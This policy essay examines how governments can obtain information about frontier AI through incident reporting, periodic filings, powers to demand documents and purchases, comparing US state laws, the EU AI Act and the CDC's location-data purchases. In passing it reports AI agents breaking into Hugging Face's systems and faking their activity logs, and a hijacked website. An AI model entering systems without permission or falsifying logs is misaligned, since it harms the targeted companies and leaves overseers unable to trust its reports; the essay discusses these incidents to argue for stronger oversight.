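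### Near misses

New York almost required developers to report near misses. An earlier version of the RAISE Act defined a "safety incident" as one of several listed events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". One was a frontier model acting autonomously "other than at the request of a user". The Hugging Face break-in would have been more likely to qualify under that wording, because nobody would have had to prove deception. Lawyers could still have disputed whether it showed an increased risk of critical harm, because the term meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced this definition of a safety incident with California's.

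The EU is not much more demanding. Sidhu and colleagues note that the AI Act's definition of a serious incident mainly covers harm that has already occurred. The code of practice asks companies to mention related near misses when they report a serious incident, but they don't have to report a near miss on its own. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed 24 countries using public information in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

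Self-driving cars show what a lower reporting threshold can achieve. Companies that test them on California's public roads must report collisions, even those without injuries. The state also has figures for how far the cars drive by themselves, so officials can calculate collisions per mile. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the AI Incident Database, which depends on press coverage. The database had only 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, with an average delay of 170 days between event and report. With press reports alone, a rise in recorded incidents could mean that the cars had become more dangerous, there were more of them, or journalists had become more interested.

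A collision is easier to recognise than a near miss in an AI system. Sidhu and colleagues list basic unsettled questions, such as when an incident begins and ends, and whether a recurring failure counts once or many times. The attack on Hugging Face by 700 agents could count as one incident or 700. If each developer chose its own counting rules, their totals would be as hard to compare as the mobile operators' counts of journeys.

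Arnold and Llerena would base the duty to report on how much officials could learn from an event. Companies would report unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. Once officials understood a type of event well, they could drop it from the list. This criterion fits the purpose of reporting better than a count of casualties, but "unexpected" is a weak test if the company decides what it expected. A more concrete rule would require a report whenever a model enters a computer system that its developer had no permission to let it use. That rule would have covered the break-in at Hugging Face and the hijacked German website without requiring officials to establish the agents' intent.

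### Quick notices and full reports

An early report can help officials contain an incident, but its author will not yet know much. If OpenAI first had good reason to believe on 16 July that its agents were responsible, and the law covered the event, a 72-hour notice would have been due on 19 July, two days before OpenAI's public statement. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 31 July. The outside investigation, which revealed the faked logs, did not appear until late August.

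If officials had received a notice on 19 July, they could have asked whether the attack was over and warned other companies that might be targets. They could not have learned why it happened, because probably nobody knew. A fuller report weeks later is more useful for deciding whether the safeguards or the law should change.

California and New York require only the early report, though a developer that learns more "may file an amended report". Under the EU code, a company must update its report at least every four weeks while the incident continues and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. New York could add similar requirements without a new law, because its office can make rules on what companies must supply after an incident. SB 53 lets California's emergency office make rules only on which federal standards may replace the state's own.

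Not every incident needs an urgent notice. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies send the authorities rapid reports of the few most severe cases and report many others on a more relaxed schedule. Their slower group includes events like the Hugging Face break-in. That schedule seems too slow for an attack on another company's systems, at least until someone has established that the attack is over.

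### Burden, over-reporting and self-incrimination

Reporting takes time from engineers who may still be trying to stop the incident. A two-step rule largely solves this problem because the first notice can be very short. Most of the work in a full report is the investigation, which a careful company would do anyway. Reporting incidents is also far less work than the hospitals' daily reports.

The complaint is stronger when a company must report the same event to several governments. From 2027, a developer could have to report to California, New York, Illinois and the EU, with different deadlines and forms. All three states let a federal standard replace their own reporting rules if it is at least roughly as strict. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the Illinois version. But the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so for now the states would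 help more by agreeing on a single form.

Broad duties can also overwhelm officials with trivial reports, which is why Bommasani and colleagues wanted to start with a narrow set of harms. Larger fines make this worse, because a company that could lose $600 million for leaving out an incident will probably report anything that might qualify. Automated monitoring also produces many alerts, and someone has to separate the real incidents from the false alarms.

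There are few frontier developers, though. If ten companies each sent 20 near misses a month, an office would receive 200 reports, which a small team of specialists could read. Arnold and Llerena would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports. A regulator could ask for routine near misses in quarterly batches and require prompt notice only when a model had reached someone else's systems or its developer had lost control of it.

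Self-incrimination is the most serious of these objections. American corporations have no constitutional right to withhold evidence against themselves, but a company that expects its report to start a lawsuit has a reason to define incidents narrowly and write down as little as possible. In Illinois, reports go directly to the attorney general. California's suit against OpenAI may also discourage other companies from disclosing incidents, although Hugging Face had already made this one public.

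Aviation treats accidents and near misses differently. Airlines must notify the government of accidents immediately. For lesser events, pilots and other staff can send a confidential report to NASA, which removes their names before sharing it. The aviation regulator may not use these reports to punish the people who filed them, except in cases of accidents or crimes, but it can still investigate with evidence from elsewhere. It waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days and had no other violation in the past five years.

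*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar division for AI. Developers would have to disclose severe incidents, and the US standards agency, NIST, would run a voluntary, anonymous database for other incidents. The inequality shows why protecting reports from use in court could work. With a $1 million fine and a one-in-five chance of discovery, the company reports only if R, its cost of reporting, is below $200,000. If most of its $5 million cost came from lawsuits that a report might start, this protection could bring R below that threshold without a higher fine.

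Anonymity would protect AI companies less than it protects pilots. There are tens of thousands of pilots, but only a few companies could have 1,200 agents in a hacking test, so specialists would quickly guess which one had filed the report. Protection against legal use of the report would therefore matter more to an AI company than anonymity. This protection should cover the contents of a near-miss report but leave the underlying conduct open to investigation. Otherwise, a company could escape responsibility for its negligence by reporting it. There is little reason to protect reports of severe incidents, since victims need to be able to sue.

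### An AI version of the hospitals' condition of payment

The hospital rule had force because nearly every hospital depended on payments from Medicare and Medicaid. Frontier developers earn most of their money from private customers, so no single public payment gives a government the same leverage over them. A government would have to use something else that the companies need.

From 2027, a large developer must have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid its share of the state oversight office's costs to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. But the statement covers only owners, addresses and contacts, and it remains valid if the developer fails to report an incident. The penalty for having no statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is a small sum for a large developer.

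The legislature could make the statement lapse whenever an incident report is overdue. The company would then have to stop operating its models in New York. That penalty would be severe, but a company could reasonably expect officials to hesitate to impose it, because hospitals, schools and businesses would lose the models they use. Patients would have suffered in a similar way if the government had cut off a rural hospital.

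Insurers could also press companies to explain incidents. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers require a structured forensic report on what went wrong before they settle a major claim. These reports would be more detailed than the state forms. However, they would go only to the insurer unless the law required a copy for the government, and they would cover only incidents that led to a large claim. The richest developers could also choose to bear their own losses instead of buying insurance.

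A state could more credibly forbid a developer to release its next model while a required incident report was missing or incomplete. Existing customers would keep the models they already used, and the developer would pay for the delay. If a late launch cost it $100 million, and reporting still cost $5 million, it would do better to report whenever the chance of discovery was above 5%. The chance is probably much higher for an attack on another company, but it may be lower for an incident that only the developer's own staff could see.

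## Regular filings and powers to demand information about capabilities

Incident reports don't cover dangerous models that have not yet caused an incident. To learn about such models, a government can require companies to file information on a schedule, or it can give officials the power to demand information when they want it. California and New York rely mainly on filings, while the EU has strong powers to demand information. American securities law also produces filings about AI companies, though Congress wrote it to protect investors.

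### Summaries of risk from internal use

Both states require a developer to publish a report on each new model it releases, but not on models it uses only internally. These models often have the fewest safeguards. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and internal systems that can edit a company's code or start training runs.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to summarise for the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months, any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Developers submit the summaries through a confidential portal, described on the office's page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

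A duty to summarise risk assessments produces little information if the developer hasn't done any. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a reporting duty depends on risk assessments but sets no minimum standard for them, companies have a reason to skip them or do them less rigorously. SB 53 offers some protection against this. A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses the risks of internal use, and the state can fine it for breaking that framework. But the developer writes the framework, and a vague one is hard to break. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards and "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

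According to the same analysis, legislators weakened the bill before passing it by removing the internal-use assessments from public disclosure and cutting the top penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, which is about $1 million every eight minutes.

Officials also receive only summaries, without the test data or methods behind them. A developer could write that it had assessed a new coding agent and found the risk low, and the state would have no technical means of checking. Both states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

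The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives officials somewhat more control than California's SB 53. A developer in California can replace the three-month schedule with another "reasonable" one by telling the state in writing, whereas New York's office has to agree to the change. New York's office may also share the internal-use summaries with other government bodies. SB 53's sharing clause lets California give incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the federal government but does not mention the summaries.

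Arnold and Llerena find such limits confusing, because information about unreleased models probably matters most to national security, and states often lack the expertise to deal with it. If a summary suggested that an internal model could help design a pathogen, the federal government would be much better able to respond than a state emergency office.

### Finding out whom to ask

Regulators usually begin by establishing that the law covers a company. They can then require information, judge whether the company has complied and, if necessary, penalise it. Kwon and Casper point out that the first step can fail for internal models. Whether the law applies may depend on how much computing power a company used to train a model, and the company need not reveal this until officials know that the law applies.

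The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights. But officials would need to know which developers to ask, and the bill's ban on releasing a model without complying would not affect a model that the developer kept in-house. A developer could break the law undetected for years unless an employee spoke up or the company released the model.

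New York's disclosure statements will require large developers to identify themselves. Developers must renew the statements every two years or when the information changes, and the state will publish a list of the companies that have filed. California has no such register. New York's statements do not cover models, so officials will not learn from them what a developer is running internally.

The revenue threshold leaves another gap. Suppose a laboratory has $10 billion from investors and no products. It trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and uses it only for its own research. Because its revenue is below $500 million, it does not have to give either state an internal-use summary or file a disclosure statement in New York. Such a company is especially hard to observe from outside because it has no customers.

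New York's office could learn about large developers' internal models because its power to make rules covers more than incidents. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the office received this power in the final version of the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026. The office may consider any further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. For example, it could ask large developers to list every frontier model in training or internal use, with the computing power used and the date staff began working with it.

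In September 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a more complete solution. Its draft rule relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government survey industries important to national defence. Each quarter, companies would have had to notify the bureau if they planned in the next six months to train a model with more than 10^26 operations or acquire a very large computing cluster. They would then have had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions about training, the security of the model's weights and the results of tests in which people try to make the model misbehave.

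This design largely avoided the circular problem, because companies would have identified themselves before the model existed and answered detailed questions afterwards. It also had no revenue threshold. But the draft rule never took effect. It carried out President Biden's executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The duty would have been harder to drop if Congress had written it into law.

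### How quickly a filing goes out of date

METR reported in November 2026 that AI time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that it completes half the time. If growth continues at this rate, the horizon t months after a test will be 2^(t/3.6) times the horizon in the test. Suppose a company reports a horizon of 10 hours:

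| Age of the information | Growth since the test | Horizon by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.21 times | 12 hours |
| 3 months | 1.78 times | 18 hours |
| 6 months | 3.17 times | 32 hours |
| 12 months | 10.1 times | 101 hours |

A quarterly report would therefore understate the horizon by a factor of about 1.8 just before the next one arrived. The delay could easily be longer. If the company took a month to write each report and officials took another month to read it, their information would be five months old by the time they finished the next report, and the true horizon would be about 2.6 times the reported one.

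The trend describes the field as a whole. An individual company's progress is less smooth because it jumps when a new model is ready. Danger also does not rise in proportion to the length of the software tasks a model can complete. Officials could adjust an old figure for the usual rate of growth, but they would not learn from this that a model had begun to do something new, such as faking its activity logs.

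Frequent or urgent reports also have drawbacks. Arnold and Llerena cite an argument from METR and other evaluators that periodic reporting saves time and removes a reason to rush assessments before a release. If a company must finish an assessment before launching a model, every extra week of testing may delay the launch. With a fixed quarterly date, testers can report what they know and keep testing into the next quarter. A fixed date also works for models that have no release date.

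Kwon and Casper suggest adding reports triggered by changes in capability. Deciding which changes count is difficult, and under both SB 53 and the EU's code of practice the company largely makes that decision. At METR's rate of growth, a company could call each weekly update minor because it lengthened a model's time horizon by only 4.5%, but 13 such updates would lengthen it by 78% over a quarter. Comparing each new version with the last one reported to the government would keep these small changes from adding up unreported.

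A company could, for instance, send a short notice whenever its best model's horizon had grown by half since the last report, which would happen about every two months at the current rate. The full assessment could remain quarterly, so testers would not have to rush.

### What companies tell investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, called an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic's S-1, which became public in October 2026, disclosed that Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. The figure made headlines in several countries, including in LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). Around the same time, Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic said it was close to a threshold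 of drastically faster progress.

An AI regulator would want these facts, and they come with a stronger guarantee than an ordinary announcement. Investors can sue a company over a material falsehood or omission in its registration statement, and the damages can be far larger than SB 53's $1 million fine. But no official has confirmed the figures. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) includes the standard warning that neither the SEC nor any other regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus.

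The 90% figure is less informative than it seems. Kwon and Casper cite a conversation in autumn 2025 in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said AI was already writing about 90% of the company's code. The two figures may not measure the same thing. If they do, the share hardly changed in a year when the models improved enormously. The share can't go above 100%, so it is no longer a good measure of progress.

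The filing also reported that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024, a measure that can keep growing. TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) presented this as a 45-fold rise in productivity. But the engineers may not have done 45 times as much useful work, since some of the code may be longer than necessary or written for experiments that fail. Neither figure shows to what extent Claude chooses which experiments to run, which matters more for judging whether AI is beginning to direct its own development.

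Anthropic had published something closer to that a month earlier, though no law required it. It estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D work, and released the figure with three measurements meant to convey the pace of AI development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Because the 26% is Anthropic's own estimate, based partly on its models' ratings of the work, it is weaker evidence than a count of code, but it is more useful for answering a regulator's question.

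Securities law requires companies to disclose what would matter to a reasonable investor, and these disclosures sometimes help governments too. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, which gives officials an idea of how much larger its future models could be. He also reads Anthropic's filing as placing AI that improves AI at the core of its business plan, and as warning that the company will lose to its rivals without such AI.

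Investors have less use for the results of a biological weapons test unless they threaten sales. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated most problems with controlling its models as ordinary business risks. He worries about AI more than most prospectus readers, so he might have found any company's account inadequate. But a company selling shares has a reason to stress what its models can do and play down what could go wrong.

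Securities filings also cover developers unevenly, because private companies can avoid most of them. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has to file, but it earns so much from advertising that a remarkable result in its AI laboratory might not be significant to its investors. The filings are useful to a regulator mainly for checking what a company has disclosed elsewhere. If a developer told investors that AI now did much of its research, and told California that internal use posed little risk, an official would have good reason to ask the developer to reconcile the two statements.

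### Europe's power to demand documents and test models

Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand information from developers of general-purpose AI models. It can request the technical documents they must keep, including test results, and any other information it needs to judge whether they have complied with the Act. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline.

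Article 92 allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate a model itself if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate "systemic risks", which include large-scale threats to public health or safety. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation of these risks by alerting the office. The Commission can demand access to the model through the developer's application programming interface (API) or by other technical means, including access to source code, and it can appoint outside experts to do the testing.

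The European Commission's power to evaluate models goes well beyond that of American and British testers, who need companies' consent. A company that refuses the Commission access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Evaluating a model also lets the Commission run tests that nobody has run before, whose results it could not get by demanding documents.

The Commission could not use these powers until 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties began. Just Security criticised this delay in April, when European bank supervisors were trying to learn what Claude Mythos Preview could do. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the Commission has used its powers since August, because it need not announce a request and officials must keep what they receive confidential.

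The AI Act also requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, 10^25 training operations. Because developers plan large training runs in advance, this notice can arrive before training ends. It is similar to the notice in the abandoned American rule, but the threshold is ten times lower.

Regulators still get less information about models that companies use only internally. Under the code of practice, a developer sends the AI Office a detailed report with test results when it places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper note that for a purely internal model, regulators mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety procedures. In their reading, most models that a company uses internally would still fall under the act, because building a model into a working system counts as placing it on the market. No court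 has settled the point, and a developer that used a model only in California could contest this reading.

The Commission could still ask such a developer for more, but only if it knew what to ask for. Kwon and Casper make this criticism of all powers that depend on a request. It would help to start with a broad question, such as which models above the threshold the company's staff are using and what tests the company has run on them.

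### The Data Act and emergencies

The EU has a second power to demand data, which grew partly out of the pandemic. When the Commission wanted phone location data in 2020, it had to rely on operators to share it voluntarily. It proposed the Data Act in February 2022, and since September 2025 the Act has allowed public bodies with an "exceptional need" to demand data from private companies.

The act recognises two kinds of need. The first is an officially declared public emergency, such as an epidemic, a natural disaster or a major cybersecurity incident, when officials cannot get the data in time by other means. A company has five working days to refuse or ask for changes, and larger companies must supply the data free of charge. The second is a specific public task outside an emergency, such as producing official statistics. For these tasks, officials can demand only non-personal data, must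 pay fairly for it, and must first have tried to get it in other ways, including buying it at market prices.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to narrow the act. Its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU technology law, would limit these demands to public emergencies. A statistical office that wanted figures on how firms use AI would then need another legal basis or another way to get them.

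The act does not exempt AI companies, and its definition of data is broad enough to include their logs and test results. Suppose attackers used AI agents to shut down hospitals in three countries, and the governments declared an emergency. Health officials could ask an AI company how many of its accounts had recently tried to scan hospital networks and what kinds of equipment they had looked for. The answers could help other hospitals decide what to disconnect first.

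But the act would be a poor tool for routine oversight of AI. Authorities cannot use it to investigate crimes or administrative offences, so police could not use it to find the attackers, nor could the AI Office use it to build a case against the developer. It covers only data that a company already holds, so officials could not use it to order a new test. Authorities can also use it only after an emergency has begun, when it is too late for knowledge of a model's capabilities to help prevent it.

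### Trade secrets, leaks and fishing expeditions

Companies have good reasons to resist broad powers to demand information. Details of how a developer trains and tests its models can be worth billions of dollars to a rival. Officials move between government and industry, and public records laws can expose documents that a company supplied in confidence. Kwon and Casper accept these concerns as legitimate but argue that other industries have solved similar problems. American drug companies give regulators detailed trial plans and results before their products go on sale, and nuclear inspectors work inside power stations with access to live monitoring data.

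Existing laws limit public disclosure of what developers report. In California and New York, public records laws exempt the summaries that developers file about internal use of their models. Both states also let developers redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, as long as they keep the full versions for five years. The EU requires its officials to keep the information they receive confidential.

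Protecting the information from thieves is harder. A government office that held every frontier developer's test results and security plans would be an obvious target for foreign spies, and governments do lose secrets. In 2015 the US government discovered that hackers had stolen the personal records of more than 21 million people from its personnel office. Criminals could also make immediate use of stolen instructions for getting past a model's safeguards.

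Governments can partly address this problem by collecting less. Officials can read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises, or test a model through a secure connection without copying its weights. Kwon and Casper also doubt that such material is very secure at the companies now, since competition gives developers a reason to deploy internal models quickly and put off expensive security work. Even so, keeping another copy in a government office creates another opportunity for theft, so a regulator should have to show that it can protect information before it demands to hold any.

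The last objection is that officials may use broad powers to demand large amounts of material in the hope of finding something wrong, or to single out a company they dislike. This fear is realistic in the United States, where the government used export controls in June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. A formal power to demand information could limit such behaviour if officials had to give their reasons in writing and companies could challenge them in court. The EU's requirement to state a purpose serves this aim, though "assessing compliance" is a broad purpose.

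However, if strict limits let officials ask only about models they already suspected, they would again miss models they had not heard of. The law could address this by requiring stronger safeguards for more detailed requests. Every developer above a computing threshold, whatever its revenue, would regularly file a short list of its models, their uses and the tests it had run. Officials would receive this list without having to suspect anything, and it would contain few secrets. To see full test results or examine a model, they would have to give a specific reason, such as a sudden jump in capability or a missing test.

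## Buying information

A government that cannot persuade a company to share information, and has no law to compel the company, may still be able to buy it. In 2021 the CDC bought data on the movements of Americans' phones from two companies. It got the data quickly and cheaply, but the details caused a scandal when they came out a year later.

### The CDC's phone location data

SafeGraph gathers location data from phone apps and from other data sellers. In April 2020 it offered its data free to the CDC and other organisations, according to Gizmodo. SafeGraph's Nick Singh told Federal News Network that about 1,000 organisations had joined a consortium using the data. The most popular data sets showed how well people in each neighbourhood were social distancing and how many people were visiting businesses.

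The offer lasted about a year. Rochelle Walensky (2022), the CDC's director, told a senator in a letter that the agency paid SafeGraph $420,000 in April 2021 for a year's access. In June it paid $208,000 for a year of data from Cuebiq, a similar company whose data had also been free until then. Google continued to provide its county figures for free.

SafeGraph supplied weekly counts of visits to particular places, along with the neighbourhoods visitors came from. For example, a line of data might show that 140 phones visited a supermarket in one week and 60 of them came from the same few streets. The data covered "at least 20 million active cellphone users per day", according to a press report that Senator Ron Johnson (2022) quoted in a letter to the CDC. If that figure is right, the CDC paid about two cents per phone for the year. Cuebiq's data included the share of phones that were at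 home at a given hour.

Both companies grouped the figures so that CDC staff never saw an individual's movements or name. They also added random errors and left out areas with too few phones. Cuebiq let only five CDC employees use its platform, and its own staff reviewed each table before the CDC could download it.

The purchase was fast because the data already existed and CDC staff had been using them for a year. The CDC could also skip the usual competition between suppliers because the health department had a standing justification for pandemic purchases from a single company. According to the award notice, CDC's *SafeGraph Aggregated Mobility Insight Data* (2021), the CDC placed its SafeGraph order on 16 April, two days before the justification expired. The Paperwork Reduction Act, which slowed new questions to hospitals, did not delay the purchase because it involved only one company.

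### Wider uses and the backlash

The CDC's documents listed 21 possible uses for the SafeGraph data. Some were directly about the pandemic, such as hourly checks on activity in curfew zones and counts of visits to pharmacies that gave vaccines. Others had little to do with it, such as studying trips to parks, physical activity and migration around natural disasters. The CDC wanted the whole agency to have access to the data.

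Walensky defended the longer list as a way to save money, because the CDC would not have to buy the same data twice. She added that work beyond COVID-19 had been limited. Avoiding a second purchase was sensible, but the CDC had cited the pandemic to avoid competition, so it should have bought data for other purposes through the ordinary competitive process.

The list became public in May 2022, after the technology news site Motherboard obtained the documents through a freedom of information request. Motherboard's Joseph Cox reported that the CDC had planned to track visits to schools and to study how well policy was working in the Navajo Nation. Two days later, Senator Johnson wrote to the CDC to ask who had approved the purchase. In *Sen. Johnson Asks CDC Why It Bought Location Data* (2022), the privacy group EPIC objected that much of the planned use focused on children, religious groups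 and Native Americans. Critics pointed out that Google had banned SafeGraph from its app store in 2021.

The CDC had publicly disclosed the purchases and both prices in 2021, in the SafeGraph notice and in CDC's *Mobility Insights Data* (2021), but those notices described only pandemic work. If the CDC had published the full list of uses then, it would have had to defend them a year earlier, but it would have looked less like it had something to hide.

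Walensky replied that the CDC had not used the data to check whether people obeyed COVID-19 orders, and could not have done so. That is too broad. *CDC Bought Phone Data to Monitor Americans’ Compliance With Lockdowns, Contracts Show*, in The Epoch Times, a conservative newspaper that obtained both contracts, quotes plans to examine "compliance" with movement restrictions. The CDC could have learned that a neighbourhood was ignoring a curfew, though not which residents were out. Researchers have warned, however, that people with other information about someone may be able to pick that person out of supposedly anonymous data.

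Governments still have good reason to buy such data. Officials who close schools and restaurants should find out whether the closures change what people do. Two CDC studies in 2020 used the free data for this. One found that people in four metropolitan areas moved around less after social distancing measures began. The other found that movement fell under stay-at-home orders and rose once states lifted them. After a hurricane, officials could also use phone counts to learn within days how many people had left a district, which would be hard to do with a survey.

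Location data have gaps and do not represent every community equally, as the digital rights group CDT warned in *Use of Aggregated Location Information and Covid-19* (2020). CDT still thought aggregated data could be part of the response to Covid-19 if the people using them accounted for privacy and under-represented communities.

SafeGraph also sold to other customers, so a refusal by the CDC would have done little for anyone's privacy. But public money supports a trade that many phone owners know nothing about. Pixel Envy's *The CDC Paid for Location Data From Millions of Phones* called it "totally legal but horrific" that almost anyone could buy such data. This is an argument for regulating the whole trade, because a rule that stopped only the CDC from buying would leave the data available to everyone else.

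It is less clear that the CDC got much for its money in 2021. The Epoch Times reported that the agency had published no studies using the data after it began paying, and that a spokesman gave no examples of how it had used them. Walensky's letter cites four studies, three of them from 2020, when the data were free. The CDC also used the data for a public website on mobility trends, and staff may have used them in unpublished work. But Walensky did not name a decision that the purchased data had changed.

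The contracts barred the CDC from passing the data to other agencies, including state and local health departments, though it could share summaries of its own analysis. When the contracts expired in 2022, the CDC lost access to the data and kept only its results. In 2023 it held an open competition for a new contract of up to five years, described in CDC (2023). This time it listed evacuations, environmental hazards and outbreak investigations among the uses from the start, according to GovForum's *Aggregated Mobility Data to Support CDC/ATSDR Public Health Priorities*. Five companies bid, and the winner's contract was worth up to $4.6 million, according to OrangeSlices' *$5M CDC Aggregated Mobility Data to Support CDC/ATSDR Public Health Priorities*. About ten weeks passed between the first notice and the award notice, which is quick for a five-year purchase but slow for an emergency.

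### What a government can buy about AI

The nearest AI equivalent is data on adoption. Companies that process business payments or payroll can often see which firms pay for AI tools and whether those firms are hiring. Like phone locations, these records are by-products of another business, and the seller can aggregate them before handing them over. The sale does not require an AI developer's consent, because the data come from another company. Given the CDC's experience, a labour ministry that bought such data should negotiate the right to share them with other agencies.

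An agency can also buy an ordinary account with an AI company and test the model itself. This costs little and needs no special agreement, but the agency gets only the version on sale, with its safeguards on, and only after release. The company may notice the tests and can close the account. The bank supervisors who wanted to examine Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 could not have bought access this way.

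An agency that uses AI in its daily work learns things the developer may not know. Claude Gov, the version Anthropic made for national security agencies, gives each prompt a risk score that Anthropic cannot see, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The government could use such records to study how its staff use AI and where the AI fails. As a customer, the CDC learned about safeguards in 2025 when the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with the agency to fix the problem.

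Finally, a government can pay specialists to design or run tests, as the British AI Security Institute did when it built its simulated network with SpecterOps. The government can then decide what to test, and the testers do not depend on the developer for their income. But even the best testers cannot examine an unreleased model unless its developer gives them access.

### What procurement rules make vendors reveal

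A government that buys AI for its own work can require disclosure in the contract. In a December 2025 memo, the White House budget office told US agencies to obtain at least four things when they buy a language model: the vendor's rules on acceptable use, a document describing the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report problems. Leading developers already publish much of this. Under the executive order that the memo implements, agencies are to avoid demanding model weights or other sensitive technical data where practicable.

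The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for the whole federal government, proposed to go much further. In March, it released the first draft of a standard clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft would have required contractors to identify every AI system they used to carry out the contract (Fox Rothschild, *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean*, 2026) and to disclose changes to models (Gibson Dunn, *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements*, 2026). It would also have required reports on how AI systems were used and performed, and set deadlines of one to 72 hours for reporting incidents (Wiley, *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*, 2026). California gives developers 15 days to report most incidents.

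The duty would often have fallen on a company that did not have the information. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person firm that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The tool runs on another company's AI model, which the firm uses under standard online terms it cannot negotiate. The firm would have had to certify that the AI company complied with every part of the clause, but had no way to make the AI company answer its questions. A duty on the AI company itself would work better.

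On 17 June, GSA proposed a narrower clause that focuses on protecting government data in language models, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). Vendors would still have to supply documentation, but Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that they could leave out trade secrets. That exception may reassure vendors, but it often covers the test methods and training details that a regulator most wants to see. GSA also retreated from its demand for a licence to use contractors' AI for "any lawful Government purpose".

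Britain asks for less. PPN 017, a government procurement note from February 2025, gives departments optional questions about whether bidders used AI to write their bids and whether they will use it to provide the service. A separate standard requires central government departments to publish records of some of the algorithmic tools they use, including who supplied them. Departments have to write these records, so they need enough information from suppliers.

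In both countries, these rules mainly help a government understand what it is buying. It would not learn from them about a model that the developer keeps for itself, or about an incident in the developer's own research. Even the March draft would have bound only companies that sold to the government or supplied its vendors.

### What money cannot easily buy

A government can buy only what a company chooses to sell. Cuebiq removed visits to churches, prisons, military sites and other sensitive places from its location data. This protected people's privacy, but it also meant the CDC could not use the data to study who went in and out of prisons, which had some of the worst outbreaks of the pandemic. An AI company makes a similar choice when it sells access to its released models but keeps its most capable one for its own staff.

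Companies have little reason to sell news of their own failures. In the earlier example, reporting an incident cost a developer $5 million, so it would want more than that from a buyer. It would also have to reveal that something had happened before the government could make an offer. Paying well for incident reports would also reward companies for having incidents. Governments can buy reports from security firms that investigate break-ins for the victims, but those firms see little of what goes on inside the developer.

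A buyer also does not know what a piece of information is worth until he has it, and by then he has acquired it without paying, as Kenneth Arrow pointed out in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). An agency might want a report on whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. A thorough report is worth $1 million to the agency and a superficial one is worth nothing, but the agency cannot tell which it is getting. If it thinks half of all reports are thorough, it will pay at most $500,000. Thorough testing costs $600,000, so no seller will do it. The agency gets only superficial reports, although a thorough one would have been worth $400,000 more than it cost to produce.

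The CDC avoided this problem because its free year worked as a trial. An agency buying AI tests could instead design its own tests, demand the raw logs and repeat a few of the attempts before paying in full.

Licences can stop an agency from using what it has bought. The CDC's contracts kept the data from local health departments that might have acted on it. A similar term in an AI contract could prevent a cybersecurity agency from warning a power company about a weakness it had found, or a regulator from using test results against the developer in court. An agency should settle these rights before it signs, because it has little bargaining power afterwards.

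The last problem is that a government may want a company's product and also need to regulate it. Officials who rely on a model may be slow to publicise its dangers, and may use regulation to get better terms from the company. In May 2026 government lawyers defended banning Anthropic as a security risk while other officials were working out how to use its Mythos model against cyber threats, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

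### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

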